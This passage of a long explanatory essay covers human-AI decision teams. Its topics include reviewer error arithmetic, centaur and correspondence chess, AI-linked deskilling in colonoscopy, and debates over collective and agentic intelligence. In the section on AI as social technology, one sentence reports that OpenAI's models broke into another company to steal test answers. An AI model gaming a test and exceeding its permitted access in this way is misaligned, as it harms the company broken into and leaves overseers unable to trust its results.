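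This behaviour is an assumption of the model, but experiments give it some support. Amin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Nikhil Agarwal and others in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances, because the radiologists combined the predictions poorly with what they knew. To avoid the mistake, a doctor would have to know what information the AI had used. Few tools for doctors make that easy to see, and it is even harder to tell with a chatbot trained on the same textbooks the doctor studied.

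The arithmetic of averages and votes implies that even someone who weighs advice sensibly gains little if the machine tends to be wrong on the same cases. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) considered a person who does not know exactly how good the machine is. They proved that a cautious way of using the machine's forecasts is certain to help if the machine tends to err in the opposite direction to the person and its forecasts have at least some relation to the truth. If the two tend to err in the same direction, the guarantee requires a better machine or a worse person, and it disappears as their errors become more alike.

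The errors of people and OpenAI's GPT-5 models had a correlation of 0.22 for forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments and 0.96 for a large set of questions about future events. The second figure probably exaggerates the similarity, because sensible forecasters all err in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The people in this data set also had about twice the squared error of someone who always says 50 percent, so they were not a good stand-in for skilled forecasters.

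Byun and Wilder also tried instructions meant to make the model's errors more useful. Telling it to argue against the obvious view brought the correlation for the survey experiments down to −0.34. No other instruction turned a positive correlation negative, and even with this one, the best combination reduced the error of people's adjusted forecasts by only about 6 percent. Developers may have to train models to notice what people miss, since instructing them to do so seldom works.

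### Keeping the two judgments apart

All these errors occur when a person has to decide what to do with a machine's advice. Berger and his co-workers tested a design that removes that step, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

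The tree was more accurate than a person with an AI adviser in all ten data sets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. When the AI was right in a disagreement, tie-breakers sided with it 71 percent of the time, about twice as often as advised people changed their minds. When the AI was wrong, tie-breakers rejected its answer only 47 percent of the time, while advised people rejected it 80 percent of the time. The gains outweighed the losses because the AI was right in 77 percent of all cases.

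The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If those gaps stayed the same, the tree would lose its advantage once the AI was right in fewer than about 53 percent of cases. A hospital might also prefer the adviser if the AI's rare mistakes were dangerous.

Whether the tree beats the AI alone is a separate question. It overturns the AI's answer only when both people independently disagree with it, so it works like a majority vote among two people and a machine. If the people's errors are unrelated to the AI's and to each other's, the tree beats the AI whenever

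h² × (1 − a) > (1 − h)² × a

The left side is the chance that both people are right and the AI is wrong, and the right side is the chance that both people are wrong and the AI is right. For people who are right 70 percent of the time, the condition holds if the AI is right less than about 84 percent of the time. With an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, the tree achieves synergy by scoring 82.6 percent, compared with 75.4 percent for the same people advised by the same AI.

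Real people's errors overlap with the AI's, as the tie-breakers' 47 percent shows, so the actual limit is lower. When advised people scored below the AI in Berger's data, the tree narrowed the gap but was not certain to close it. The tree did badly when people had no skill at the task. People detected fake hotel reviews with 51 percent accuracy and the AI with 87 percent, so the tie-breaker was little better than a coin toss.

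Two other features of the test favour the tree. Berger and his co-workers simulated the tree from judgments people had already made alone, so nobody served as a tie-breaker. A doctor who knows she sees only disputed cases might judge them differently. The tree also uses a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task, while the advised person has no human help. Some of the tree's advantage may come from the extra person rather than the separation. A fairer test would give both designs the same amount of human time.

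The extra cost may still be worth paying, because the tie-breaker can be a senior expert who sees only the disputed cases. When Berger and his co-workers simulated a weak first judge and a strong tie-breaker, this arrangement did 17 points better than the weak judge with an AI adviser. A clinic could have trainees read every scan and its most experienced doctor review only the disputed ones, perhaps a third of the total.

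Other researchers combine separate judgments by calculation. Felipe Yáñez and three colleagues weight each judgment by its maker's confidence, and their method works with any number of people and machines, according to the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior. It can work well only if more confident judgments are more accurate, which is doubtful for some experts and some language models. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a 2025 study by Nikolas Zöller and others, who found that mixed groups of people and AI systems diagnosed written cases more accurately than groups of either alone.

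This is the best support so far for Goldberg's idea of Multiplicity. But it supports pooling separate answers, whereas most people now take working with AI to mean talking with a chatbot.

### Dividing the work and learning from results

A pair can also avoid disputes by giving each partner the parts of a job it does better. In the 2024 meta-analysis, more than 95 percent of the systems had a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance. Those three showed a small gain over the better partner that could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues again found better results where people and AI divided the work. They examined many features of the experiments without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so the finding should be tested in an experiment before it is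 used as a rule for designing teams.

One way to divide the work is to train an AI to answer when it is likely to be right and otherwise pass the case to a person. This helps only if the person is better than the AI on those cases, which may also be the hardest ones for people.

In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) recommend a framework in which people set the goals, weigh competing values and sign off on important decisions, while the AI checks for inconsistencies, keeps records and points out assumptions. They report that clinical teams of doctors and AI can outperform either alone when the doctors are trained to question the AI's output and the system gives evidence for its answers. The framework draws on many fields, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

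Having the AI explain its answers does not seem to be enough for a person and an AI together to beat either one alone. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither an explanation of the AI's answer nor a statement of its confidence made a detectable difference. Explanations can make both right and wrong advice more persuasive. The 2026 update found that people improved more on their solo performance when the AI explained its answers, but it did not report that explanations helped the pair beat the better partner.

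Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think people need practice working with a machine for the pair to beat both alone. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that a typical participant judged about 30 cases in one session, without practising first or being told which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included such feedback. Few participants therefore had a chance to learn when to trust the machine, and Kahneman and Klein would count that chance to learn as a basic condition for skilled intuition.

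The pair tended to beat the better partner when participants had both explanations and feedback (g = 0.30), but tended to do worse when they had explanations without feedback (g = −0.31). Explanations may be useful mainly to people who can find out afterwards whether the explanations were good. The evidence is thin, because only 24 comparisons had both features and the interval for their result runs from −0.18 to 0.48. The studies also differed in other ways, and none of them assigned feedback at random.

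Feedback is also much easier to give in a laboratory, where the experimenter already knows which reviews are fake. A radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result and, like a bail judge, learns the outcomes of only some of her decisions.

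## Will people still improve decisions as machines get better?

Practice may make people better partners for machines, but the machines are improving too, so the partnership could be temporary. In *Gwern about centaurs*, avturchin (2018) relayed the writer Gwern's forecast that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years, because people would soon be "only a liability". Chess is a good test of this forecast because people and computers have played it together since 1998 and every game has a result.

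### How two amateurs beat the grandmasters

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ games to 2½. The next year he introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer before choosing a move. He drew the first match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Both men used the same software and no computer played alone, so the match did not test whether a person with a computer plays better than the computer does.

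Freestyle chess tournaments allowed that comparison, because anyone could enter with any mixture of people and computers, a team that players call a "centaur". ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two Hydra machines, which ran on special chess hardware, failed to reach the last eight of a 2005 tournament. An anonymous team called ZackS won, beating the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a strong colleague and computers of his own, by 2½ to 1½ in the final. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the winners as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with three ordinary computers.

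Some grandmasters in the tournament were rated about 1,000 points higher than they were. The Elo system predicts that a player rated that far below an opponent will score about one point in 300 games.

Kasparov told the story in a 2010 essay, quoted in Hear Ye!'s *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), and it became a parable. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method can beat a strong machine, and even a strong player who uses a machine badly. Luck is a poor explanation for the result, because ZackS had scored 12½ points out of 15 before the knockout rounds, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

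But the parable makes the two men sound more ordinary than they were. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they explained that they knew how each of their programs judged different kinds of position. Stephen had tried out one opening in hundreds of games on the chess server, and the pair used it to win their decisive game against Dobrov, in which their preparation covered the first 17 moves. Although they were amateurs at chess, they were experts at using chess programs, which the grandmasters were not.

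### How long the advantage lasted

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan tested whether centaurs were generally better than chess programs, known as engines. He compared 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 with about as many by engines alone, using a stronger engine from 2013 to evaluate the moves. The centaurs chose the move it rated best more often, and took 85 of the top 100 places on that measure, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average. The comparison is a little unfair to the centaurs because some of the engines had more time to calculate. It still suggests that centaurs had a modest advantage rather than the rout in the parable.

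By 2014, centaurs (people playing with chess engines) had only a small advantage over engines playing alone. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) described 96 games between the two, of which the centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13, a score of 56 percent. But they had White, which moves first, in 54 of those games. They scored 65 percent with White and 44 percent with Black, so with equal numbers of each they would have scored about 54 percent. That is an advantage of roughly 30 Elo points, which could be luck in so few games. A centaur team led by Anson Williams won the tournament (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014), but most of the entrants were centaurs.

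Nickel's report shows that people still contributed by choosing openings, deciding which positions deserved more computing time, and comparing engines that disagreed. They also made mistakes. In one game Erdogan Günes had a winning check with his queen, but several engines rated the position as level. He trusted them and settled for a drawn ending. In a later test, Stockfish, one of the leading engines, found the win in three minutes, while another engine took well over an hour. A player who suspected a win could have let Stockfish run longer.

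In a similar tournament in 2017, an engine finished first and the best centaur third.

Correspondence chess provides a longer record, because players have days for each move and its international federation allows engines. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes his own results. In 1996 he won a major tournament with nine more wins than losses. In 2017 he still beat the Russian champion with a bishop move that engines had overlooked because it seemed at first to lose a piece. A few years later he won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. He thinks neural-network engines have left people very little to find.

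The next final was even closer, with 55 draws and no wins by late November 2023, according to *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a forum thread begun by Uski (2023). A month later, after one of the finalists had died, there were nine wins. Nickel (2025) reports in *Not all draws are the same* that by 2025 about 98 percent of games in many correspondence tournaments ended in draws.

These draws are weaker evidence against the human player than they seem. Perfect chess probably ends in a draw, so when every player has a nearly perfect engine, a person could add skill and still not win. The draws do show that adding a person gains little. A program now does even the centaur's old job of choosing between engines, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024).

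The popular essay *How To Become A Centaur* argues that a person with an engine beats the engine alone because the two are good at different things. In chess that was true for perhaps ten years after 2005. People and engines still had different strengths after that, but the person's strengths no longer affected the result.

### When a reviewer starts to do harm

A reviewer who once improved a machine's decisions can start to make them worse even if her own skill doesn't decline, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a machine answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions and a reviewer checks every answer. She corrects 60 percent of the wrong answers and overrules 5 percent of the right ones, which is her false-alarm rate.

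| Machine's error rate | Machine's errors | Errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 450 | 850 |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 475 | 675 |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 495 | 535 |

As the machine improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. If e is the machine's error rate, c the share of errors she corrects and f her false-alarm rate, she helps only while

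e > f / (c + f)

With her figures, the hospital or bank that employs her would make fewer mistakes without her checks when the machine's error rate is below 0.05/0.65, or 7.7 percent. With the best machine in the table, she causes most of the remaining errors.

How often an AI must be wrong before people can improve its decisions varies greatly from one group of people to another, as medical counts collected by Campagner and colleagues show. Radiologists looking for knee injuries corrected about 65 percent of their AI's errors but spoiled about 20 percent of its right answers. At those rates, they could help only an AI that was wrong nearly a quarter of the time or more, and theirs was wrong 20 percent of the time. Endoscopists judging growths in the bowel corrected 42 percent of errors and spoiled 5 to 6 percent of right answers. Their AI was wrong 27 percent of the time, and its error rate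 could fall to about 12 percent before they began to do harm.

A sensible reviewer would overrule a better machine less often, so her false-alarm rate could fall. But suppose the machine is wrong 1 percent of the time and she catches 60 of its errors in 10,000 answers. To improve on its decisions, she must wrongly overrule fewer than 60 of the 9,900 right answers, which means a false-alarm rate below about 0.6 percent instead of 5 percent.

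### What people know and what they want

A commenter on Gwern's forecast objected that results from a game with limited options and nothing hidden do not carry over easily to other activities. Both chess players can see the whole board, whereas a doctor may know something a machine does not, such as that her patient has stopped taking his pills. Even in chess, ZackS used facts that were not on the board. They guessed from Dobrov's past games how he would reply to their opening, and when he began to spend minutes on each move, they concluded that he had not prepared for it.

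This advantage lasts only as long as the machine lacks the fact. If the doctor typed a note about the pills, the machine could take them into account. Supplying evidence instead of overruling the answer would avoid most of the false alarms in the table. But a machine that questions patients, as the best diagnostic systems already do, may find out about the pills without her. People also overestimate how much their private knowledge helps, as did most of the New York bail judges who overruled a program.

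People also set the goal, but chess can't be used to measure how much that contributes because its rules fix the goal. Correspondence players have begun to change those rules, though. Nickel describes a 13-player tournament, begun in November 2025, to test a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. A win earns five points. In a draw, the player with more material left gets three points and the opponent gets one, or each gets two if material is equal.

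Some readers disliked the idea. One predicted that players would stop sacrificing pieces and that draws would rise to almost 100 percent. An engine could help test that prediction by playing thousands of games under the new rules, but it could not determine whether the result was a better game, because that depends on what players and spectators enjoy.

So a person can contribute a goal without being good at reaching it. But setting the goal may take very little time. Once the federation has chosen its scoring system, the engines can play for those points without further help. Similarly, a hospital that had decided how to weigh missed cancers against needless operations might not need anyone to check each scan.

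### Rare and unfamiliar errors

The table gives all errors equal weight. The reviewer may be worth keeping if the machine's remaining errors are disasters and hers are small delays. With a machine that is wrong 1 percent of the time, she corrects 60 errors and causes 495, so she does more good than harm only if the errors she corrects are, on average, more than about eight times as bad as the ones she causes. If the machine is wrong only 0.1 percent of the time, they must be more than about 83 times as bad.

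She also has to recognise the serious errors. The American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky tested whether a person can do this by teaming up with Rybka, an engine from 2008, for four games against the much stronger Stockfish 5. *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* (Naroditsky, 2014) describes how they got their only draw. He chose an opening that Rybka rated poorly and blocked the position so completely that neither side could make progress. Stockfish misjudged this kind of position, rating its own side clearly ahead while it moved its pieces back and forth for 50 moves until the rules ended the game.

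But they lost the other three games. Based on the two engines' ratings, Rybka alone would be expected to score about 0.8 points in four games, and with Naroditsky it scored 0.5. Naroditsky blamed himself for much of this. In the second game he was tired and played a losing pawn move that Rybka had briefly preferred, without thinking it through. Four games are too few to show that he made Rybka worse, but his insight into blocked positions did not make up for the 240-point rating gap between the engines.

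A reviewer could do better by checking only the kinds of case in which the machine is weak. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 cases are of an unusual kind and contain 60 of the machine's 100 errors. If the reviewer from the table checks only those 500, she corrects 36 errors and makes 22 right answers wrong, which leaves 86 errors instead of 100. If she checks all 10,000 cases, 535 errors are left. A driverless-car company could use people this way at road works.

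This works only if somebody knows in advance which cases are unusual. A new kind of failure may turn up among the 9,500 cases that nobody is checking. Keeping a person on those cases as a safeguard lowers accuracy every day, and it helps only if she notices the failure when it happens.

### Useful work for the weaker partner

Economists have a different reason to expect that people will still have work to do, even if machines are better at everything. Under the principle of comparative advantage, which goes back to David Ricardo in 1817, each partner should do the work for which it gives up the least of something else.

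Suppose a hospital's AI can read 60 scans or draft 30 treatment plans in an hour. A doctor can read 6 scans or draft 5 plans in an hour, and her work is as good as the AI's. The AI is faster at both tasks, but it could read two scans in the time it takes to draft one plan, while the doctor could read only 1.2. The hospital has ten hours of the AI's time and ten of the doctor's, and it needs 150 plans.

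| Who drafts the plans | Plans | Scans read by the AI | Scans read by the doctor | Total scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts all 150 | 150 | 300 | 60 | 360 |
| Doctor drafts 50, AI drafts 100 | 150 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The hospital reads 40 more scans if the doctor drafts plans, although the AI drafts them six times as fast as she does.

The argument requires machine time to be scarce. The doctor's 50 plans take her ten hours and save an hour and 40 minutes of AI time. If the hospital can rent more AI time at $6 an hour, her work is worth $10 to it. Comparative advantage therefore gives her something useful to do but doesn't guarantee her a living wage. Shortages of chips and electricity would make machine time more expensive and her work more valuable.

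The example also assumes that her plans are as good as the machine's. If one in ten of them harmed a patient and the machine's did not, the extra 40 scans would not be worth the harm. The doctor also doesn't improve any of the machine's decisions, since she only frees its time for other cases. The argument therefore fails for centaur chess, where the team chooses one move at a time and a player who chooses worse than the engine has no other job to take over.

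### Do people lose the skills that checking requires?

The reviewer in the table kept her skill while the machine improved. Real reviewers may lose skill by relying on the machine, and would then start to make decisions worse sooner.

The study that doctors discuss most, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that points out possible growths in the bowel, and patients were then randomly assigned to a colonoscopy with or without it, according to The Hospitalist. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some before the tool arrived and some after. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer),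 fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. If a loss of skill caused the whole fall, 60 more patients in every 1,000 went home with an undetected adenoma.

Other explanations are possible. The study randomly assigned patients to AI after 2021, but its comparison of patients before and after was not randomised. Margondai and colleagues summarise a critique by Ahmad, who noted that these two groups differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find. The study also did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they do most of their searching. If the doctors had lost skill, one would expect two related measures to fall as well, but neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warned against blaming AI alone, in Science Media Centre Spain's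 *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

The fall was larger in the centres that had started with higher detection rates. This surprised the researchers, who had expected experienced doctors to be less affected. But a centre whose rate is unusually high partly by luck will tend to drop back anyway, so some of this pattern may have nothing to do with AI. This tendency cannot easily explain why the rate fell across the four centres combined.

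Research on pilots makes a loss of skill more plausible. A 2014 study by Casner and others, which Margondai and colleagues cite, found that automation left pilots' ability to fly by hand largely intact but weakened their understanding of what was happening, their ability to diagnose a failure and their sense of what to do next. Their minds also wandered more. A reviewer needs the abilities that weakened. If the reviewer in the table lost about a fifth of her ability to catch errors, the same proportion as in the Polish study, she would start to do harm when the machine's error rate fell below 9.6 percent instead of 7.7 percent.

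Older tools give some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues report that two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved pupils' skills. Another review, covering more than 400,000 older adults, found less mental decline among those who used technology, though people whose minds are still sharp may use more of it. But calculators leave the pupil to decide which sum to do, whereas a language model can do the whole assignment.

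Later work has not settled whether using AI erodes people's skills. In a 2025 experiment, 83 percent of the people who wrote an essay with a language model could not quote from it accurately straight afterwards. Only 54 people took part, a comment published in 2026 criticised the analysis, and being unable to quote an essay does not show a loss of writing skill. A 2026 review by Margondai and colleagues found no field evidence of professionals losing skill through AI other than the Polish study.

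The Decoder reported that experts want doctors to practise regularly without AI and hospitals to monitor their results. If AI does find more growths, patients are worse off when doctors practise without it. An earlier randomised trial of similar tools found no such benefit. In a hospital where that was true, practising without AI wouldn't harm patients, but the hospital would also have little reason to buy the tool.

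### Contributions that accuracy does not measure

A reviewer's corrections, a centaur chess player's choice between two engines and a doctor's hunch about a scan are valuable only when they are right more often than the machine would have been. As machines improve, these contributions become less valuable, and people can slow the decline only by getting better themselves or by concentrating on cases where machines do poorly.

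A patient's consent, a promise, and an apology from the surgeon whose operation went wrong all keep their value as machines get better at weighing the odds. They matter even though none of them makes a decision more accurate and some make it less so. That doesn't settle who should have the final say when they conflict with accuracy.

Chess engines now find better moves than people do, but people still want to know what players like Magnus Carlsen will do. Naroditsky wrote in 2014 that even Carlsen, then the world champion, would have no chance in a short match against a leading engine. Yet one weekly issue of The Week in Chess in June 2026 collected 7,064 games. Engines took away much more of what correspondence players contributed, because those players had days to look for the best possible move and engines can now find it in seconds.

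## Are decisions made by single minds or by organisations and networks?

A chess move comes from one player, one engine or a small team, but most important decisions outside games involve larger groups. When a central bank raises interest rates, a committee votes after reading forecasts based on prices that millions of buyers and sellers have agreed. Goldberg's Multiplicity was a claim about how groups of people and machines could decide well. Some social scientists and AI researchers now go further and argue that intelligence has always belonged to groups. They think it is a mistake to watch for a single machine that outthinks a single person.

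### Intelligence that grows like a city

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) made this argument in a short *Science* paper, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, calling the picture of the singularity as "a single, titanic mind" almost certainly wrong.

James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas all have ties to Google. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president of the company. Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, and Bratton, a philosopher of technology at the University of California, San Diego, are visiting researchers on a Google team he founded, according to the biographical note under Antikythera's *The Silicon Interior*, an earlier post by the three. Google sells AI agents, and the essay presents a world full of them as the natural next step.

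Evans and his co-authors hold that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of organising, while individual brains stayed the same. Among primates, intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language let people pass on knowledge, so that no one had to rediscover it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions plan over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, but the system worked anyway. Language models learn from what people wrote, so Evans and his co-authors see the models as a continuation of the same process. They expect eight billion people to deal with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions, with intelligence "growing like a city".

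This history is good evidence that better organisation can make a society far more capable, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Human brains hardly changed between the Sumerian scribe and the modern accountant, so organisation was the only thing people could improve. AI companies can also improve the individual model, and much of their progress since 2017 came from doing so.

Good's argument also applies to networks of machines, because his loop needs machines that design better machines, and a million cooperating agents could do that as well as one could. Evans and his co-authors write that the intelligence explosion "is already here". They complain that fear of one giant mind leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist", but the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence would apply no matter how many programs made up the superintelligence.

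### Debate inside a reasoning model

The essay's evidence from AI is an experiment by Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), including Evans and Agüera y Arcas, in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and the researchers noticed that this text often reads like several people arguing.

To measure this, the researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary chat models from the same two families. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then read the working for each answer and counted four kinds of conversational behaviour: asking and answering a question, shifting to another viewpoint, setting viewpoints against each other, and reconciling them. Its ratings agreed fairly well with a human rater's.

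After adjustment for length, since longer texts have more room for such features, the share of workings with more than one question-and-answer exchange was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for its ordinary counterpart, and about 46 points higher for QwQ-32B than for its own. Shifts of viewpoint were also more common, by 21 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 38 points for QwQ-32B.

Counting could not show that the conversation helped, so the researchers tried increasing it in a small model that imitates DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns. From the 32,768 patterns it found, they chose one that becomes active on words such as "Oh!" in conversation, and added it to the model's activity while the model solved arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. On 1,024 puzzles, accuracy rose from 27.1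 percent to 54.8 percent. When they suppressed the pattern, accuracy fell to 23.8 percent.

Doubling a score is a big effect, but the researchers had specifically selected this surprise pattern. When they amplified conversational patterns chosen at random, accuracy was only about 4 points higher than with random patterns of other kinds. Surprise seems to help much more than conversation in general. It also made the model check its result against the target nearly six more times per puzzle. A person working alone who said "oh, wait" and checked again would improve in the same way, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the model is a society.

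In the team's statistical analysis, checking and similar habits account for a little over a fifth of the gain. The rest is labelled a direct effect, which means only that it came by some route the analysis did not measure.

In a third experiment, the team trained a small model on the puzzles and rewarded it almost entirely for right answers and not at all for conversation. Over 250 rounds its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent, and questions and clashes of viewpoint became more common. Reconciliation barely increased, so the voices competed without combining their ideas. Models that had first studied solutions written as dialogues learned faster than those that had studied the same solutions as monologues. In one pair, the dialogue model reached 38 percent accuracy after 40 rounds and the monologue model 28 percent. But the model that had not studied any solutions first eventually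 caught up with the one that had studied dialogues.

These results are reasonable evidence that arguing with itself helps a model solve puzzles, but not much evidence about societies. All the voices come from one model with the same training and information, so they lack the private knowledge, separate interests and risk of being fired for disagreeing that people in a real group can have. The number of voices is the judging AI's estimate. That AI identified the speakers in transcripts of real debates with about 73 percent accuracy, but a model's working has no true speakers to check its estimates against. Kim and his colleagues leave open whether the model is simulating a group or is a single mind imitating one.

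Evans and his co-authors were less careful in *Science*, where they wrote that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on hard problems, although they had amplified conversation only in a smaller model on one kind of puzzle. In that puzzle, the model can also check immediately whether its sum comes to 32, but a central bank's committee has no such test for the right interest rate.

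### Do groups of AI agents become wiser?

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was a public trial of a real society of agents early in 2026. About 1.5 million agents joined, nearly a hundred for every human observer. They founded a parody religion, issued digital coins and debated their own rights. Antikythera reported that in little more than a week the site had become a "spam-choked moonscape". The three authors concluded that agent societies need better design, which is fair, but the episode is also evidence that putting many agents together does not by itself produce intelligence.

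Petter Holme, who studies networks, replied to the *Science* essay on his blog in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026). He wrote that groups have mechanisms of collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, and that science now produces less for each unit of effort than it once did. He suggested, without measurements, that the two forces may now be in balance and that neither people nor AI trained on their knowledge may get much further. AI solved open mathematical problems in 2026, which is evidence against such a limit in at least one field. Holme also warned, more convincingly, that companies may optimise agents for profit until the agents no longer resemble people, and that we could then learn nothing about them by comparing them with human society.

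Copies of one model are the cheapest group of agents to build, but *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites research in which populations of agents developed collective biases, and other work linking dense communication to premature agreement on scientific ideas. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) points out that researchers usually check whether debate between copies improves the answer, but seldom whether the written argument produced that answer. Hospital staff who read a transcript of three copies debating a diagnosis could therefore mistake the arguments in it for the actual reasons for the diagnosis.

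*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), separates two advantages of human organisations. Many people can work in parallel, and people with different specialities can achieve things that a uniform group cannot. Copies of a model plainly have the first advantage. The team considers it an open question how far copies can have the second, even when given different instructions.

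### Like a market, or like electricity

Evans had earlier co-written a rather different account, also in *Science*. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argued that we should not think of large models mainly as intelligent agents. It compared them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know. A price, for example, summarises the circumstances of thousands of producers in one number, and a buyer can act on it without knowing what they are. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application likewise draws on thousands of earlier applicants.

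This comparison draws attention to who gains and who loses. Publishers have always wanted writers' work cheaply, and writers have wanted cheap distribution. A few companies now own models trained on nearly everything on the internet, which strengthens the distributors. Farrell and his colleagues complained that people in the technology industry often reduce such questions to "a simple battle between machines and humans". They also pointed out that people had to fight for libel law, deposit insurance and financial regulators after print and banking spread.

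The weak part of their case is the claim that large models are no more agents than a library catalogue is. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company to steal test answers, and a catalogue cannot act in this way. Evans himself now writes of "billions of interacting minds, human and non-human alike". His former co-authors Farrell and Shalizi still consider it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they write that "The Singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution". Although steam engines did not design better steam engines, the comparison is a useful reminder that people have lived through change nobody could foresee or control.

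Thomas Malone of MIT, who worked on both Woolley's study of group intelligence and Vaccaro's of human-AI teams, defined a supermind in his 2018 book *Superminds* as a group of individuals who act together in ways that seem intelligent. He classified these groups by how they make decisions. In a hierarchy the people at the top decide or delegate, in a democracy members vote, in a market buyers and sellers agree, and in a community people follow shared norms. In what he called an ecosystem, whoever has the most power gets their way. Adding a clever machine affects each type differently. A machine that forecasts better may improve a hierarchy's decisions without changing who is in charge, while in an ecosystem it may only make one member more powerful.

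Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, prefer to compare AI with electricity and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they objected that utopians and pessimists both treat AI as "a separate species". They call AI normal as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. In slides of the same name for the World Bank, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method from the products that use it and from the slow process by which people and organisations adapt. He sees a big gap between what models can do and what products deliver.

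Evidence about AI's abilities therefore bears on only part of the claim. Their 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, calls it strange that a disappointing release, GPT-5, won them readers, since a single product should not change anyone's view of AI's long-term course. By the same reasoning, one impressive model in 2026 does not refute them. Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) treats whether AI is normal as the fundamental question. A hostile reply from the same year, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, attributes the original essay's popularity mainly to people wishing it were true, which may be right but would not make the essay wrong.

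A better objection is that slow adoption in hospitals and law firms does not slow AI companies, where an intelligence explosion would start. These companies are the fastest adopters of their own products, and AI now writes most of Anthropic's code. Conversely, Axios wrote in August that even a rapid explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about most of the economy but wrong about AI companies, which matter most to Good's argument.

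### A society made mostly of machines

Evans and his co-authors concede that most of the minds in their future society will not be biological. If there were a trillion agents, eight billion people would make up less than 1 percent of the total. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if present trends in chips, spending and software lasted another ten years, companies could run ten billion times as much AI as today. For every copy now running, there would be more than one copy per person. They don't predict that the trends will last.

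A minority can still be in charge, as the owners of most companies are, so describing the future as plural leaves open who would be in charge of it.

A group of agents can be a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues allow that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working at once. Their test is whether the system could reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. They suggest such a system could also arise from individually less capable agents, for example in a fully automated corporation.

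AI organisations could also be structured in ways that human ones cannot. If a manager can supervise ten people, a firm with 100,000 workers needs five levels of management, and information gets lost at each. An AI chief executive might talk to every worker directly, and its agents could copy themselves and share what they learn. Such an organisation could be closer to a single mind than any human company is, which weakens the contrast between the city and the giant brain that the *Science* essay depends on.

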